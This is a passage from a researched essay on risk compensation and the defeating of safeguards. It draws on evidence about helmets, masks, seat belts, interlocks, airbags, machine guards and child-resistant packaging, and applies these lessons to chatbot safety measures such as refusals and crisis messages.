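Most studies of actual cyclists, by contrast, do not support risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) found 23 studies, of which 18 gave no support to risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. Both supportive studies, including the balloon game, came from the same laboratory. This count could hide some compensation, because careful people are more likely to wear helmets in the first place. Three of the studies avoid this problem by observing the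 same cyclists with and without a helmet, and the reviewers judged that none of them supported risk compensation. In one of the three, however, regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without their helmets. The reviewers are strictly correct that this does not show that putting on a helmet makes anyone reckless, but it does look like an adjustment to risk.

Any increase in risk-taking would have to be large to cancel the benefit of bicycle helmets. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) describes two large analyses in which helmets cut the odds of a serious head injury in a crash by 60% and 69%. If we take odds as a rough guide to risk, cyclists would have to crash about two and a half to three times as often to cancel that benefit.

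The pandemic led to many new studies, because officials worried that people in masks would stop keeping their distance. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) had experimenters ask more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions on the streets of Paris, starting from a meter away. Pedestrians came 1 to 4 centimeters closer when the experimenter wore a mask. The effect was larger in a virtual reality experiment with 64 people, at 12% to 18% of the distance, and it was strongest among those who thought the mask reduced their risk the most. People whose sense of risk did not change showed no clear effect. So the motive Wilde described seems to be real.

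However, his prediction of full compensation failed. The researchers put their results into a model of infection and made its assumptions as unfavorable to masks as they credibly could, including that a mask only halved the risk. Even then, standing closer never offset the whole benefit of wearing one.

Even partial compensation is hard to establish. Millest, Saeed and colleagues reviewed 47 papers in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (2024) and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments people stood closer to someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments they stood farther away or showed no difference. Yan, Bayham and colleagues used phone location data in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) and found that after mask mandates Americans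 spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and visited restaurants more. They could not tell whether this raised or lowered infections overall. They added that if people had been overestimating the danger of going out, a mandate that gave them confidence would help the economy recover.

Together, the studies best fit partial compensation. If people compensated fully, crashes or infections would rise enough to cancel the benefit of any protection, however strong, and researchers have rarely found that outside a few special cases such as Formula One. The studies of go-karts, taxis and Paris pedestrians are evidence against the opposite claim, that people never compensate. How much people compensate depends on the protection and the person, so a figure measured for cars can't be applied to chatbots.

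### When would chatbot users compensate?

In a 2000 lecture to injury prevention specialists, James Hedlund argued that people compensate for a protection only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to do so. This framework is more useful here than any single number.

Chatbot users can see a refusal or a message about a crisis line, but they can't see a classifier that silently records a score, at least until the company announces it or a newspaper writes about it. By Hedlund's rule, users should compensate less for the hidden safeguards, although the balloon game hints that people can respond to a protection without thinking of it as one.

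A safeguard would lead users to take more risk only if it made them feel safer, and it is less obvious that it does. A crisis message might, but it might also make someone feel watched or brushed off, and then they would probably say less.

Motives vary more among chatbot users than among drivers. Some users have something to gain from being less careful. Someone with a medical question would like to skip checking the answer, and a lonely person may want to keep talking. Others, such as people who only want help with a spreadsheet, may have no such motive.

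Freedom is the easiest condition to judge. Traffic, the road and the police limit what a driver can do, while a chatbot user can type anything at any hour. A company could limit some of this, for example by capping session length, but it can't stop users from believing what they read.

### Feeling safer and being blocked

Risk compensation is a response to feeling safer. A parent who leaves medicine on a low shelf because the bottle has a child-resistant cap would be compensating. A user who gets around a refusal is responding to being blocked, which is circumvention, like a driver who disables a seat belt interlock that keeps the car from starting until the belt is fastened.

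Hiding a safeguard therefore helps prevent risk compensation, because users can't feel reassured by a classifier they don't know about. But it doesn't stop users from trying to defeat the safeguard. They will still run into the classifier if it blocks the answer they want, and some will try again.

The theories of compensation also assume that people dislike harm. In Peltzman's model, drivers accept a higher chance of dying to get somewhere faster. The model doesn't cover a person in a suicidal crisis, who may, for a time, want the harm itself. Research on seat belts and brakes therefore can't predict how hard such a person will try to get around an AI's refusal, and the finding that compensation is usually partial doesn't assure us that circumvention will be partial too.

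The same person can take more risk because a safeguard exists (compensation) and also try to defeat it (circumvention). A teenager might confide in a chatbot partly because it seems safe, and months later try to get past its refusals. Timing helps distinguish the two behaviours, since compensation can begin before the chatbot has refused anything, while circumvention starts with a refusal or the expectation of one.

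### Testing it on users

Individual cases can't show whether people tell chatbots more, or rely on them more, because they believe the safeguards will protect them. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT things she hid from her therapist, but a wish not to burden anyone would explain that at least as well as trust in OpenAI's safeguards would.

Cars that do part of the driving give some reason to take risk compensation seriously. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but early systems could not detect a stationary object. In one simulator study that Vrolix describes, drivers using it braked too late for a line of stopped cars and crashed into the line more often than unassisted drivers did, even though the researchers had told them about this limit. People can evidently know that a safeguard has gaps and still rely on it. In another study, the system failed without warning,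 and four of the twelve drivers hit the car in front. But a British survey by TRL, a transport research laboratory, found that drivers with antilock brakes reported fewer accidents the more they knew about how the brakes worked. Better explanations might also help chatbot users, though the drivers who understood their brakes may just have been more careful.

A direct test would change what users believe about the safeguards while keeping the safeguards the same. Researchers could recruit adults who are not in crisis and randomly give each person one of two accurate descriptions of the same chatbot, one emphasizing its protections and the other emphasizing their limits. Before the first conversation, they would ask how safe each person felt, as the mask researchers did. Over the following weeks, they would measure how much personal information people disclosed, how often people checked important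 answers, and whether people still took their problems to others.

If 30% of people normally check an important answer and a feeling of safety lowers that to 25%, such a study would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need many more to detect an effect confined to a small minority, like the one in Israel, and that minority may matter most. Researchers could not ethically weaken protections for vulnerable users, so they would have to compare those users' behavior before and after a company changed how it described its safeguards.

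More disclosure would not necessarily be a bad result. If someone admits to suicidal thoughts because the chatbot feels safe, the system has a better chance of noticing and getting them help. It would be harmful if the chatbot then responded badly, or if the person stopped talking to anyone else. More reliance is easier to interpret. A user who stops checking medical answers because the company advertises its safeguards loses some of the protection those safeguards add.

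### Companies that compensate

Developers can also respond to protections by taking more risk, and they meet Hedlund's conditions more clearly than their users do. A company knows which protections it has added, and those protections affect its legal and public risks. It can gain users by loosening restrictions, and it is largely free to do so.

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious issues and had new tools. This is close to Peltzman's account of a driver with a new seat belt. The company wants a less restricted product, and the new protections make loosening the restrictions less risky, so it loosens them.

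The decision could still be right. If new tools cut the chance that a risky conversation ends in harm by 25%, and looser rules lead to 8% more risky conversations, harm still falls by 19%. Restrictions also have drawbacks, and the earlier ones may have been too strict. But a driver who speeds up bears much of the extra risk. When a chatbot company relaxes its rules, the company and most of its users benefit, while vulnerable users bear most of the risk. They are in the position of Peltzman's pedestrians, except that the new tools may also protect them.

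OpenAI kept adding protections in 2026, including the training to consider earlier signs of distress. The company may have been keeping ahead of the risks, or its October 2025 tools may have left an important gap. Families were still suing in October 2026, but lawsuits are a poor measure of recent changes because they can come months or years after the conversations they concern.

To find out whether loosening the restrictions cancelled the benefit of the new tools, someone would have to compare how often conversations with signs of suicidal risk got harmful replies just before the tools arrived, after they arrived, and after the restrictions loosened. OpenAI could best do this, since it has the conversations and knows the date of every change. It could also loosen the rules for a random group of low-risk adults first, and stop if their conversations got worse. An outside auditor should check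 the figures, because otherwise only the company that wants to relax the rules would judge whether doing so is safe.

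## Passive and active protection in cars

Many drivers don't fasten their seat belts at all, which is a different problem from speeding up after fastening one. Since the 1960s, regulators and car makers have tried to protect these drivers by forcing them to buckle up, buckling them in automatically, or installing protection that works whatever they do.

### Two meanings of "passive"

Car engineers call a system active if it helps avoid a crash and passive if it protects people during one. Injury researchers use the words differently, following William Haddon, a physician who ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Haddon wrote in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that an active measure requires much action by individuals and a passive measure requires none.

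The two usages can classify the same device in opposite ways. An engineer calls a seat belt passive because it works during the crash, but it is active in Haddon's sense because someone has to fasten it. Automatic emergency braking is active to an engineer and passive to Haddon, since the driver doesn't have to do anything. (*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that US regulators want to move the deadline for more robust versions from 2029 to 2031.) Haddon's sense is the useful one when a user may not cooperate, because it depends on whether the user has to act.

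Haddon meant "passive" and "active" as the two ends of a scale. A child has to turn up for a polio vaccination, but after that nobody has to keep the child away from swimming pools. Insulation and fuses protect people from electricity without their having to do anything. Haddon believed public health agencies had consistently found that passive measures work much better than those that depend on continued cooperation, so proven passive measures should have much higher priority. Kelley (1975) put the contrast more bluntly in the title *Passive vs. Active = Life vs. Death*.

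Haddon's distinction covers only whether a protection requires the user to act. If users may resist, a designer also has to ask whether they can notice the protection and whether they can switch it off. A driver does not notice an airbag until a crash. An automatic seat belt also requires no action, but the driver feels it on every trip and may be able to unlatch it.

### Belts that drivers have to fasten

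A lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45% in a car and 60% in an SUV, van or pickup, according to Kidd's *Seat belts*. Getting people to wear one took decades. Britain made manufacturers fit front belts from 1965, hoping drivers would get into the habit of wearing them. By the early 1970s, after intensive advertising, only 30% of drivers did, according to *Paternalism in Historical Context*, and belts became compulsory in 1983 after at least ten earlier attempts to pass a law. In the United States that year, only 14% of people in cars wore a belt.

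Seat belt laws increased belt use and reduced deaths. *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Increase the Use of Safety Belts* (Dinh-Zarr, Sleet and colleagues, 2001) covered 33 studies of American belt laws. The median increase in observed belt use was 33 percentage points, and the median fall in deaths was 9%.

That fall is smaller than one might expect. If belts prevent 45% of deaths and a law raises their use from 20% to 53%, deaths should fall by about 16%. This assumes that the new wearers are as likely to crash as everyone else, which is probably wrong. Dinh-Zarr and colleagues point out that the drivers most likely to have a serious crash, such as young men and people who have been drinking, are the least likely to buckle up. Some laws also exempted back seats or certain vehicles.

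The same problem persists now that most drivers wear belts. In 2024 observers found 91% of American drivers belted, but among drivers who died in 2023, only 51% were. The protection that belts give can't explain a gap that large, because if the unbelted 9% crashed no more often or severely than others, they would make up roughly 15% to 20% of driver deaths instead of about half. Lower belt use at night accounts for some of the difference, but Kidd also notes that people who don't wear belts tend to be riskier drivers. So a protection that depends on the user's cooperation tends to fail to protect the people who need it most.

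In a 2012 IIHS survey, people who wore seat belts only some of the time gave short trips, forgetfulness and discomfort as reasons for not wearing them. People who never wore them also mentioned discomfort, but said too that they thought belts were unnecessary and disliked being told what to do.

### The car that would not start

In the early 1970s the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted airbags or some other passive protection in every car. It let manufacturers instead install a warning light and a buzzer that ran for at least a minute if the driver or front passenger was unbelted. Most chose this option. Drivers quickly found that they could silence the buzzer permanently by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004).

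When it became clear that airbags would be late, NHTSA required an ignition interlock on all 1974 models, starting in August 1973. The engine started only if the driver sat down before fastening the belt, so leaving the belt permanently buckled no longer worked as a bypass.

The Transportation Research Board could find only one earlier NHTSA-funded study of the idea, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in ordinary cars, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and 56% in cars with an interlock, and the difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. People are less likely to tamper with a rental car, so these results were probably too optimistic. An IIHS study of privately owned cars had found no significant effect from the buzzer.

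The interlock worked well at first. One team of observers found 59% of drivers belted in 1974 models, compared with 28% in 1973 models with buzzers. NHTSA found about 67% belted in 1974 models in a study of 19 cities. But a third or more of the drivers were unbelted in cars that were not supposed to start without a belt.

Over time, many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock. Automotive Fleet reported that belt use in 1974 models had fallen to 29.2% in a later NHTSA survey. Most of the gain had disappeared, though belt use was still higher than the 21.1% in 1976 models, which never had an interlock.

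Congress ended the interlock requirement in October 1974, about fourteen months after it took effect. Under the U.S. Code (2009), a federal standard could no longer require an interlock, let a manufacturer use one to comply, or require a buzzer that ran for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key. The ban was part of a larger act that, according to the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), renewed the national commitment to highway safety.

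Public dislike of the interlock also led Congress to limit a milder device, the seat belt warning, to eight seconds. That limit may have done more lasting damage than the loss of the interlock. NHTSA researchers tested various reminders in 818 rental cars in Phoenix and found that 13.1% of drivers buckled up with the new short warning, compared with 12.8% with no warning. They concluded that a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, with a sensor that checked the order of sitting and buckling, would work better. But the ineffective short warning became the federal standard and remained so for decades.

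The Transportation Research Board blames the backlash partly on timing. Belts were awkward, few people believed in them and no state required people to wear them, yet drivers suddenly could not even idle the engine without buckling up.

### Belts that fastened themselves

After the interlock, Americans seemed more willing to accept passive protection. In a 1978 survey, they preferred it two to one over policies that forced people to buckle up. In 1984 the government ordered manufacturers to phase in passive protection, starting with 1987 models. Manufacturers could use airbags or automatic seat belts, and at first they mostly chose the belts.

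Some automatic belts ran along a motorized track above the door and wrapped around the driver when the car started. Others hung from the door itself and swung into place as it closed. In 1989, for *Use of Seatbelts in Cars with Automatic Belts*, Williams, Wells and colleagues watched drivers in four metropolitan areas. They also checked parked cars near Washington, DC, to see whether owners had left the belts attached.

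| Type of automatic belt | Drivers wearing the shoulder belt | Parked cars with the belt attached |
|---|---|---|
| Motorized shoulder belt, not detachable | 92% | 98% |
| Motorized shoulder belt, detachable | 83% | 92% |
| Non-motorized shoulder belt, detachable | 75% | 75% |
| Non-motorized lap and shoulder belt, detachable | 66% | 1% |

The belt in the last row, which General Motors and Honda used, was meant to be automatic, but nearly all owners unlatched it to get out and then treated it as an ordinary belt. Honda drivers wore it no more often than manual belts (75% in both cases), and General Motors drivers only slightly more often (64% against 58%). In the Ford and Toyota models with motorized belts that could not be detached, use rose from 65% to 92%. The observers worked at rush hour, mostly in affluent areas where belt use is high, so the differences are more informative than the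 levels.

People may leave a protection on even when it is easy to switch off. Drivers could detach some of the motorized belts too, but 92% of those belts were still attached. The motor moved the belt out of the way when the driver got in or out, while a door-mounted belt was in the way every time. Volkswagen had some success with an interlock on its door-mounted belts, 95% of which stayed attached, compared with 64% of similar belts in other makes. The interlock probably worked because the belt was already in place, so drivers could start the car without having to do anything to the belt.

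A more serious problem with the motorized belts was that they restrained only the chest, so the driver still had to fasten a separate lap belt by hand. In North Carolina, Reinfurt, St Cyr and Hunter (1991) found that 94.2% of drivers in these cars wore the shoulder belt but only 28.6% wore the lap belt. The automatic shoulder belt may have made people feel they were already buckled in.

A person wearing only the shoulder belt can slide under it in a crash. *Effectiveness of automatic shoulder belt systems in motor vehicle crashes* (2000) analyzed front-seat occupants in 25,811 crashes. Wearing both the lap and shoulder belts cut the odds of death by 86% compared with wearing no belt. The shoulder belt alone cut them by about 34%, but this estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Wearing only the shoulder belt also more than doubled the odds of serious chest and abdominal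 injuries. *Shoulder belts in motor vehicle crashes* (2001) found that the odds of being thrown from the car in Utah crashes were about 19 times higher with a shoulder belt alone than with both belts.

By a rough calculation that treats odds as risks, the North Carolina drivers with motorized belts would have had, on average, about 53% of an unbelted driver's risk of death. If 74% of drivers had worn complete belts and the rest nothing, which is roughly what North Carolina drivers with manual belts and airbags did, their average risk would have been about 36% of an unbelted driver's, leaving aside the airbag. So motorized belts could have been less safe than manual ones, even though more drivers used them. Williams and colleagues had expected motorized belts to be safer, based on their earlier data, in which about half of drivers fastened the lap belt. At that rate, the disadvantage of motorized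 belts largely disappears.

### Airbags

Airbags work without any action by the driver. When sensors detect a severe enough crash, an inflator fills the bag in a fraction of a second. Frontal airbags had saved an estimated 70,059 lives in the United States by the end of 2019, according to Mueller's *Airbags*, though they have also killed people.

Because the vast majority of people who died in crashes in the 1980s were unbelted, airbags had to pass a test in which a car carrying unbelted dummies hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour. An airbag has to fill very fast to stop a large unbelted adult, and this made the first two or three inches of its path dangerous. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) describes the people who were in that space as infants in rear-facing seats, short drivers who sat close to the wheel, and children, especially unbelted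 ones, who slid forward when the driver braked.

NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 people by November 1996, but it had also identified 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but they increased the overall risk of death for children under 13. Of the 351 children who died in frontal crashes from 1990 to 2003 in seats with the first type of airbag, the airbag killed 146 in crashes they would otherwise have survived. Among drivers, the proportion was about one in 400.

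From 1990 to 2008, airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, over 80% of them unbelted or improperly restrained. The designers had planned for unbelted adults sitting in the normal position, but not well enough for unbelted children.

In March 1997 NHTSA allowed a gentler test, and most manufacturers weakened their airbags within two years. Kahane found no significant change in deaths among adults, belted or not, though the agency had feared that deaths among unbelted adults might rise by as much as 16%. The rate at which airbags killed children was 83% lower in the newer vehicles than in older ones on the road in the same years.

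Parents had already removed much of the danger. In vehicles with the old airbags, the rate of such deaths among children fell 60%, from 887 per billion vehicle-years in 1990–1997 to 353 in 1998–2003. NHTSA had been urging parents to put children in the back seat, and many evidently did. This active measure was making up for a flaw in a passive one while engineers worked on a better design.

Later airbags adjust to the person in the seat. Most manufacturers now use sensors that, according to NHTSA, suppress the airbag entirely for children. Many airbags also have a higher threshold for inflating when the person is wearing a seat belt, because the belt is probably enough at lower speeds. A front airbag typically inflates for an unbelted person in a crash equivalent to hitting a wall at 10 to 12 miles an hour, and for a belted person at about 16.

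### Reminders that keep going

In 2012 Congress relaxed the restrictions from 1974, so NHTSA could require longer warnings and accept interlocks again. *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock* (Kidd and Singer, 2019) then compared the two. The 49 participants wore seat belts only some of the time and had recently been ticketed for not wearing one. Each drove two cars for a week each, and the researchers combined the results with those of an earlier study.

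A chime that lasted 100 seconds, a chime that never stopped and an interlock that limited the car to 15 miles an hour each increased seat belt use by 30% to 34%, compared with a brief, intermittent chime. An interlock on the gear shift increased it by 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the interlocks to work better than the chimes. In IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019), Kidd explains the result by suggesting that many people forget to buckle up, so a persistent reminder is enough, while people who really dislike belts get around an interlock anyway.

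Two participants also said that the interlock had suddenly slowed the car because it treated groceries or other objects as an unbelted passenger, and two felt that a sudden slowdown had almost caused a crash.

The study is good evidence about forgetful drivers but weaker evidence about determined ones, because everyone in it sometimes wore a belt and was driving a borrowed car for a week. The 1970s studies showed that people are more inclined to tamper with a car they own.

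IIHS calculated that persistent reminders in every vehicle could save nearly 1,500 lives a year, while NHTSA expects its new rule on reminders to save about 50. The estimates probably differ partly because many new cars already have a persistent reminder without the rule. Manufacturers originally had to comply by September 2026 for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats, but NHTSA (2026) has moved the deadline to September 2028.

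### When the driver is the opponent

A chime does little to stop a driver who intends to do what it warns against. An alcohol ignition interlock requires a breath test before the car will start, and courts order one for many people convicted of drunk driving. Offenders generally reoffend much less while the interlock is installed, but most of the benefit disappears once it is removed, so it seems to block drunk driving without doing much to change the driver.

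The alcohol interlock still holds up better than the seat belt interlock of 1974, probably because it has more than one layer of protection. It requires further breath tests during the trip and records failures and tampering, which the authorities can act on. A driver who disconnected the belt interlock in 1974 could expect no response.

Partly automated cars can steer and brake, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Some systems checked this by measuring slight forces on the steering wheel, and companies began selling weights that imitated a hand. In 2018 NHTSA told one of these companies to stop. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool because it measures something closer to attention.

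Since July 2024, the European Union has required new cars to include intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or makes it harder to go faster. The rules let drivers override it or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. It helps drivers who missed a sign, but those who mean to speed can switch it off in a few seconds each trip.

### Is passive protection always better?

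A fair comparison of protections depends on both how well each one works and how many people it reaches. NHTSA estimates that in frontal crashes, an airbag alone reduces the risk of death by 34% and a belt alone by 50%. In 1983, when only 14% of people wore belts, belts would have prevented about 7% of deaths in such crashes, and an airbag in every car would have prevented 34%. At today's 91% belt use, belts prevent about 45%. Belts and airbags would prevent the same number of deaths at 68% belt use, or somewhat higher, since the people who refuse belts crash more.

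Haddon was therefore right to put airbags first in 1980, when few Americans wore seat belts. Laws then got more people to wear them, and in 2019 belts saved an estimated 20,443 lives in the United States, compared with 4,330 for frontal airbags. Together, belts and airbags reduce the risk of death by 61%, a little less than the 67% expected if their effects were fully independent.

The interlock that provoked the 1974 backlash was not passive, because it forced the driver to act. The backlash is therefore weaker evidence against passive protection than it looks. Airbags met a different kind of opposition. Haddon wrote that by 1980 the federal government had spent more than 12 years in conflict over whether to require more passive protection, and the resistance he described came from car makers.

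In a chatbot, a message with a crisis line's number is an active protection, since it helps only if the person calls. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in Adam Raine's case measures how often the chatbot offered this protection, which is a bit like counting shoulder belts without checking whether people fastened their lap belts. A company would learn more by finding out how many people contact the crisis line. A refusal and a classifier that silently alerts a reviewer are both passive protections, but users see only the refusal.

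Newer airbags suggest a way to combine passive and active protection. They inflate at a lower crash speed when the person is unbelted, so the airbag makes up for the missing belt. A chatbot could similarly become more cautious, or bring in a human sooner, when someone has ignored several suggestions to seek help. Early airbags killed some children, and a protection that saves lives on average can still be deadly for a group its designers overlooked. This is a reason to test such a chatbot on the most vulnerable users before release, as far as researchers can do so ethically.

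## Why people disable guards on products and machines

People who disconnected seat belt interlocks in 1974 wanted to start their cars without a fuss, and hardly any of them wanted to be hurt in a crash. The incentive to defeat a safeguard is what a person gains by disabling or bypassing it. People tend to bypass a guard when it blocks something they want to do and the bypass is easy. Some of the best evidence comes from factories, where workers deal with the same guard all day.

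### Machine guards in German factories

Many industrial machines have an interlocked guard, typically a door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. A worker who removes or bypasses the switch can run the machine with the door open.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, surveyed 940 people, mostly safety professionals who worked in or inspected German metalworking companies. On average, respondents estimated that about 37% of protective devices were permanently or temporarily defeated. The companies' own safety specialists estimated just under a third. Of the reasons respondents gave for why people did this, 43% had to do with time: working faster, pressure to perform, or higher output.

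Inspectors also examined 202 machines with defeated guards. Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and roughly three quarters of cases required no special tool or key. Nine in ten of the guards could be restored quickly, for example before an inspection.

Workers often had little choice but to defeat a guard. They had done so on 100 of the machines for normal automatic operation, and 60 of those machines offered no safe way to reach in when the job required it. The same was true of 63 of the 82 machines on which guards were defeated for other tasks, such as setup. Where a safe way did exist, the usual complaints were that the guard hid the workpiece or slowed the work.

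Most operators didn't think defeating a guard was dangerous, and only 3% saw it as a sporting challenge. The operators rated the danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while the inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues think the operators had learned from many uneventful days to expect no harm. But there had been 27 accidents and 13 near accidents at these machines, though not necessarily because of the missing guard.

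The inspectors looked only at machines with defeated guards, so the study can't show how many equally awkward guards workers left alone. Still, the operators' reasons fit the results of a later survey of 839 people, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV). Of those surveyed, 45% said that movable guards such as doors were frequently or permanently defeated. Devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam, get in the way less, and only 15% said these were defeated that often.

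The later survey put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 27%. The earlier figure of 37% is not directly comparable because it was for devices on metalworking machines, not machines in all industries. The closest match is the later survey's figure for wood and metal companies, which was 40%. However, 57% of respondents believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous ten years.

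Managers also affect the incentive to defeat guards. Respondents whose managers tolerated the practice estimated that guards were defeated on 33% of machines, compared with 23% where managers did not. In 19 of the 202 cases from 2006, the manufacturer's own technicians had shown workers how to get around the guard.

Stricter protection may sometimes have led more people to disable guards. Most of the 202 machines dated from 1995, when European machinery rules became binding, or later. Apfeld and colleagues suspect that manufacturers were unsure how to comply and simply enclosed their machines, so that workers could no longer do their jobs with the guards in place.

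### Removing the reason before adding locks

Designers who follow ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, consider why someone would want to defeat the interlock. An amendment, ISO (2007), pointed out that an alternative operating mode can remove the temptation. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* describes the fuller, four-step process in the next edition. The designer installs the interlock properly, checks whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat it, tries to remove that reason, and adds obstacles if any of it remains. The current edition dates from 2024, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery interlocking devices associated with guards*.

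The designer can check whether workers have a reason to disable a guard by filling in a table with a row for every task, including cleaning and clearing jams. Each row records whether a worker can do the task with the guard working, and what the worker would gain without it, such as speed, a better view or fewer interruptions. If the task is impossible with the guard working, the incentive to disable it is high, however well the manufacturer has built the lock.

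Machine designers are also supposed to remove a hazard before guarding against it. Together, these rules give an order of remedies:

1. Remove the hazard, or the need to go near it. A machine that rarely jams gives workers fewer reasons to reach in.
2. Make the safe way of doing the task as easy as the unsafe way, for example with a slow mode for setting up.
3. Make defeat harder, for example with hidden switches or screws that ordinary tools can't undo.
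4. Detect defeat. If a door has to open in every work cycle and the control system never registers it opening, the system can stop the machine.

IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, likewise puts reducing the incentive to bypass a guard before obstacles and detection. A made-up example shows why the order matters. Suppose a guard adds 30 seconds to a task that a worker does 40 times a shift, or 20 minutes in all. If bypassing the guard takes 12 minutes, the worker recovers that time during the first shift. If screws that are harder to remove raise the 12 minutes to two hours, recovering the time takes six shifts, or about a week. But if a redesign also cuts the guard's delay to three seconds, it takes 60 shifts, and few people would bother. Apfeld and colleagues concluded that as long as a machine can only do its job with the guard bypassed, countermeasures will merely change how people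 bypass it.

An easier mode also has risks. Some machines have a "process observation" mode that lets a worker watch the cutting up close with reduced protection, and workers often misused it. In 69% of cases where someone had defeated a guard for a particular task, the guard stayed defeated afterward, during automatic operation. An exception is therefore safer if it ends automatically.

### Caps that parents leave off

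The US Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, quoted in *Chasing red herrings*, requires child-resistant packaging, such as caps, to be significantly difficult for children under five to open but "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". Packaging can meet this standard even if some children manage to open it.

Aspirin had to have child-resistant caps from 1972. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that the rule had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, and that children's ingestions of painkillers had risen since it took effect. He suggested that some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, and that others put bottles within reach because they were supposedly "child proof". He thought parents had become less careful with all medicines, even those without safety caps. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product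 Safety Regulation* (1985), Viscusi extended the criticism to other products, arguing that any benefit from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces these rules, was too small to estimate reliably.

Viscusi's explanation combines risk compensation with defeating the guard, two behaviors that need different remedies. A clearer warning might help parents who compensate by putting the bottle within reach, but parents who defeat the guard by leaving the cap off need a cap that is easier to use.

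Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, reached a much more favorable conclusion in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1996. He studied two decades of deaths among young children from oral prescription drugs. After adjusting for the long-term decline in such deaths and for changes in how much people used these drugs, he estimated that child-resistant packaging had reduced the death rate by up to 45%.

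Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which are not fatal, while Rodgers counted deaths. A cap that only slows a child down might prevent deaths by reducing the amount swallowed, even if the number of poisonings stayed about the same. They also studied different drugs, and Rodgers had many more years of data. Painkiller ingestions could have risen partly because people had more painkillers at home. But both economists had to estimate what would have happened without the caps, the same difficulty Peltzman faced with car safety rules, and Rodgers worked for the agency whose rule he was evaluating.

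CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972-2018* reports that poisoning deaths of children under five fell from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016–2018. Safety caps can't explain the whole decline, since medical treatment and other things also changed, but CPSC staff credit the packaging law with saving more than 900 children. So the caps probably do save lives, even if Viscusi was right that many parents leave them off.

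A recent review, *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, describes child-resistant caps mainly as a way to give an adult time to step in. It adds that more than half of child poisonings still involve substances kept in child-resistant packaging. Such packaging is so common that it would turn up in many cases even if it worked well, so this figure alone doesn't show that it fails.

If adults leave awkward caps open, an easier cap could protect children better even if it were slightly less child-resistant. Suppose one cap stops 90% of children when closed, but adults close it only half the time, so it protects in 45% of cases. An easier cap that stops 80% of children and that adults close 80% of the time protects in 64%.

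Richmond, Schwebel and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs*, using two boxes of laundry capsules, both certified as hard for children to open. They hid sensors in the boxes and gave them to 87 adults in Britain who lived with young children. People closed the familiar box within a minute of opening it 51% of the time, and a new press-and-lift box 82% of the time. Everyone used the familiar box first, so novelty may have helped the new one, but in a German trial that varied the order, more people still reported always closing the new box at the end of the day (82% against 67%). The new box also clicked when it shut properly, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the click from that of ease of use. Most of the researchers worked for Procter & Gamble, which makes the capsules.

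A parent who leaves a child-resistant cap off gains convenience, but the child bears the risk. A factory worker who defeats a machine guard, by contrast, risks his own hand. A good cap requires something that an adult can do and a toddler can't.

### Lighters and table saws

A child-resistant lighter requires less cooperation from adults than a child-resistant cap, because its safety mechanism resets after each use and they don't have to remember to close anything. The CPSC has required such mechanisms on disposable lighters since 1994.

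Viscusi and Dalafave (2022), in *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations*, compared the change in injuries among children up to age four, whom the rule was meant to protect, with the change in groups it did not target. They estimated that the rule reduced lighter injuries among these children by 71% and injuries that required a hospital stay by 85%. Viscusi is hard to convince that such rules work, since he still regards those on safety caps as counterproductive.

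Parents did relax when Viscusi and Cavallo tested an early design. Their sense of danger from lighters fell by 38% and their concern with safety by 37%. But the lighter was hard enough for children to operate that Viscusi and Cavallo still expected injuries to fall by 50% to 85%, and the later estimate of a 71% drop is in that range. The lighter protected children even when their parents were less careful. The standard still applied in late 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Wants Lighter Makers to Keep Proving Kids Can't Start Fires Easily*.

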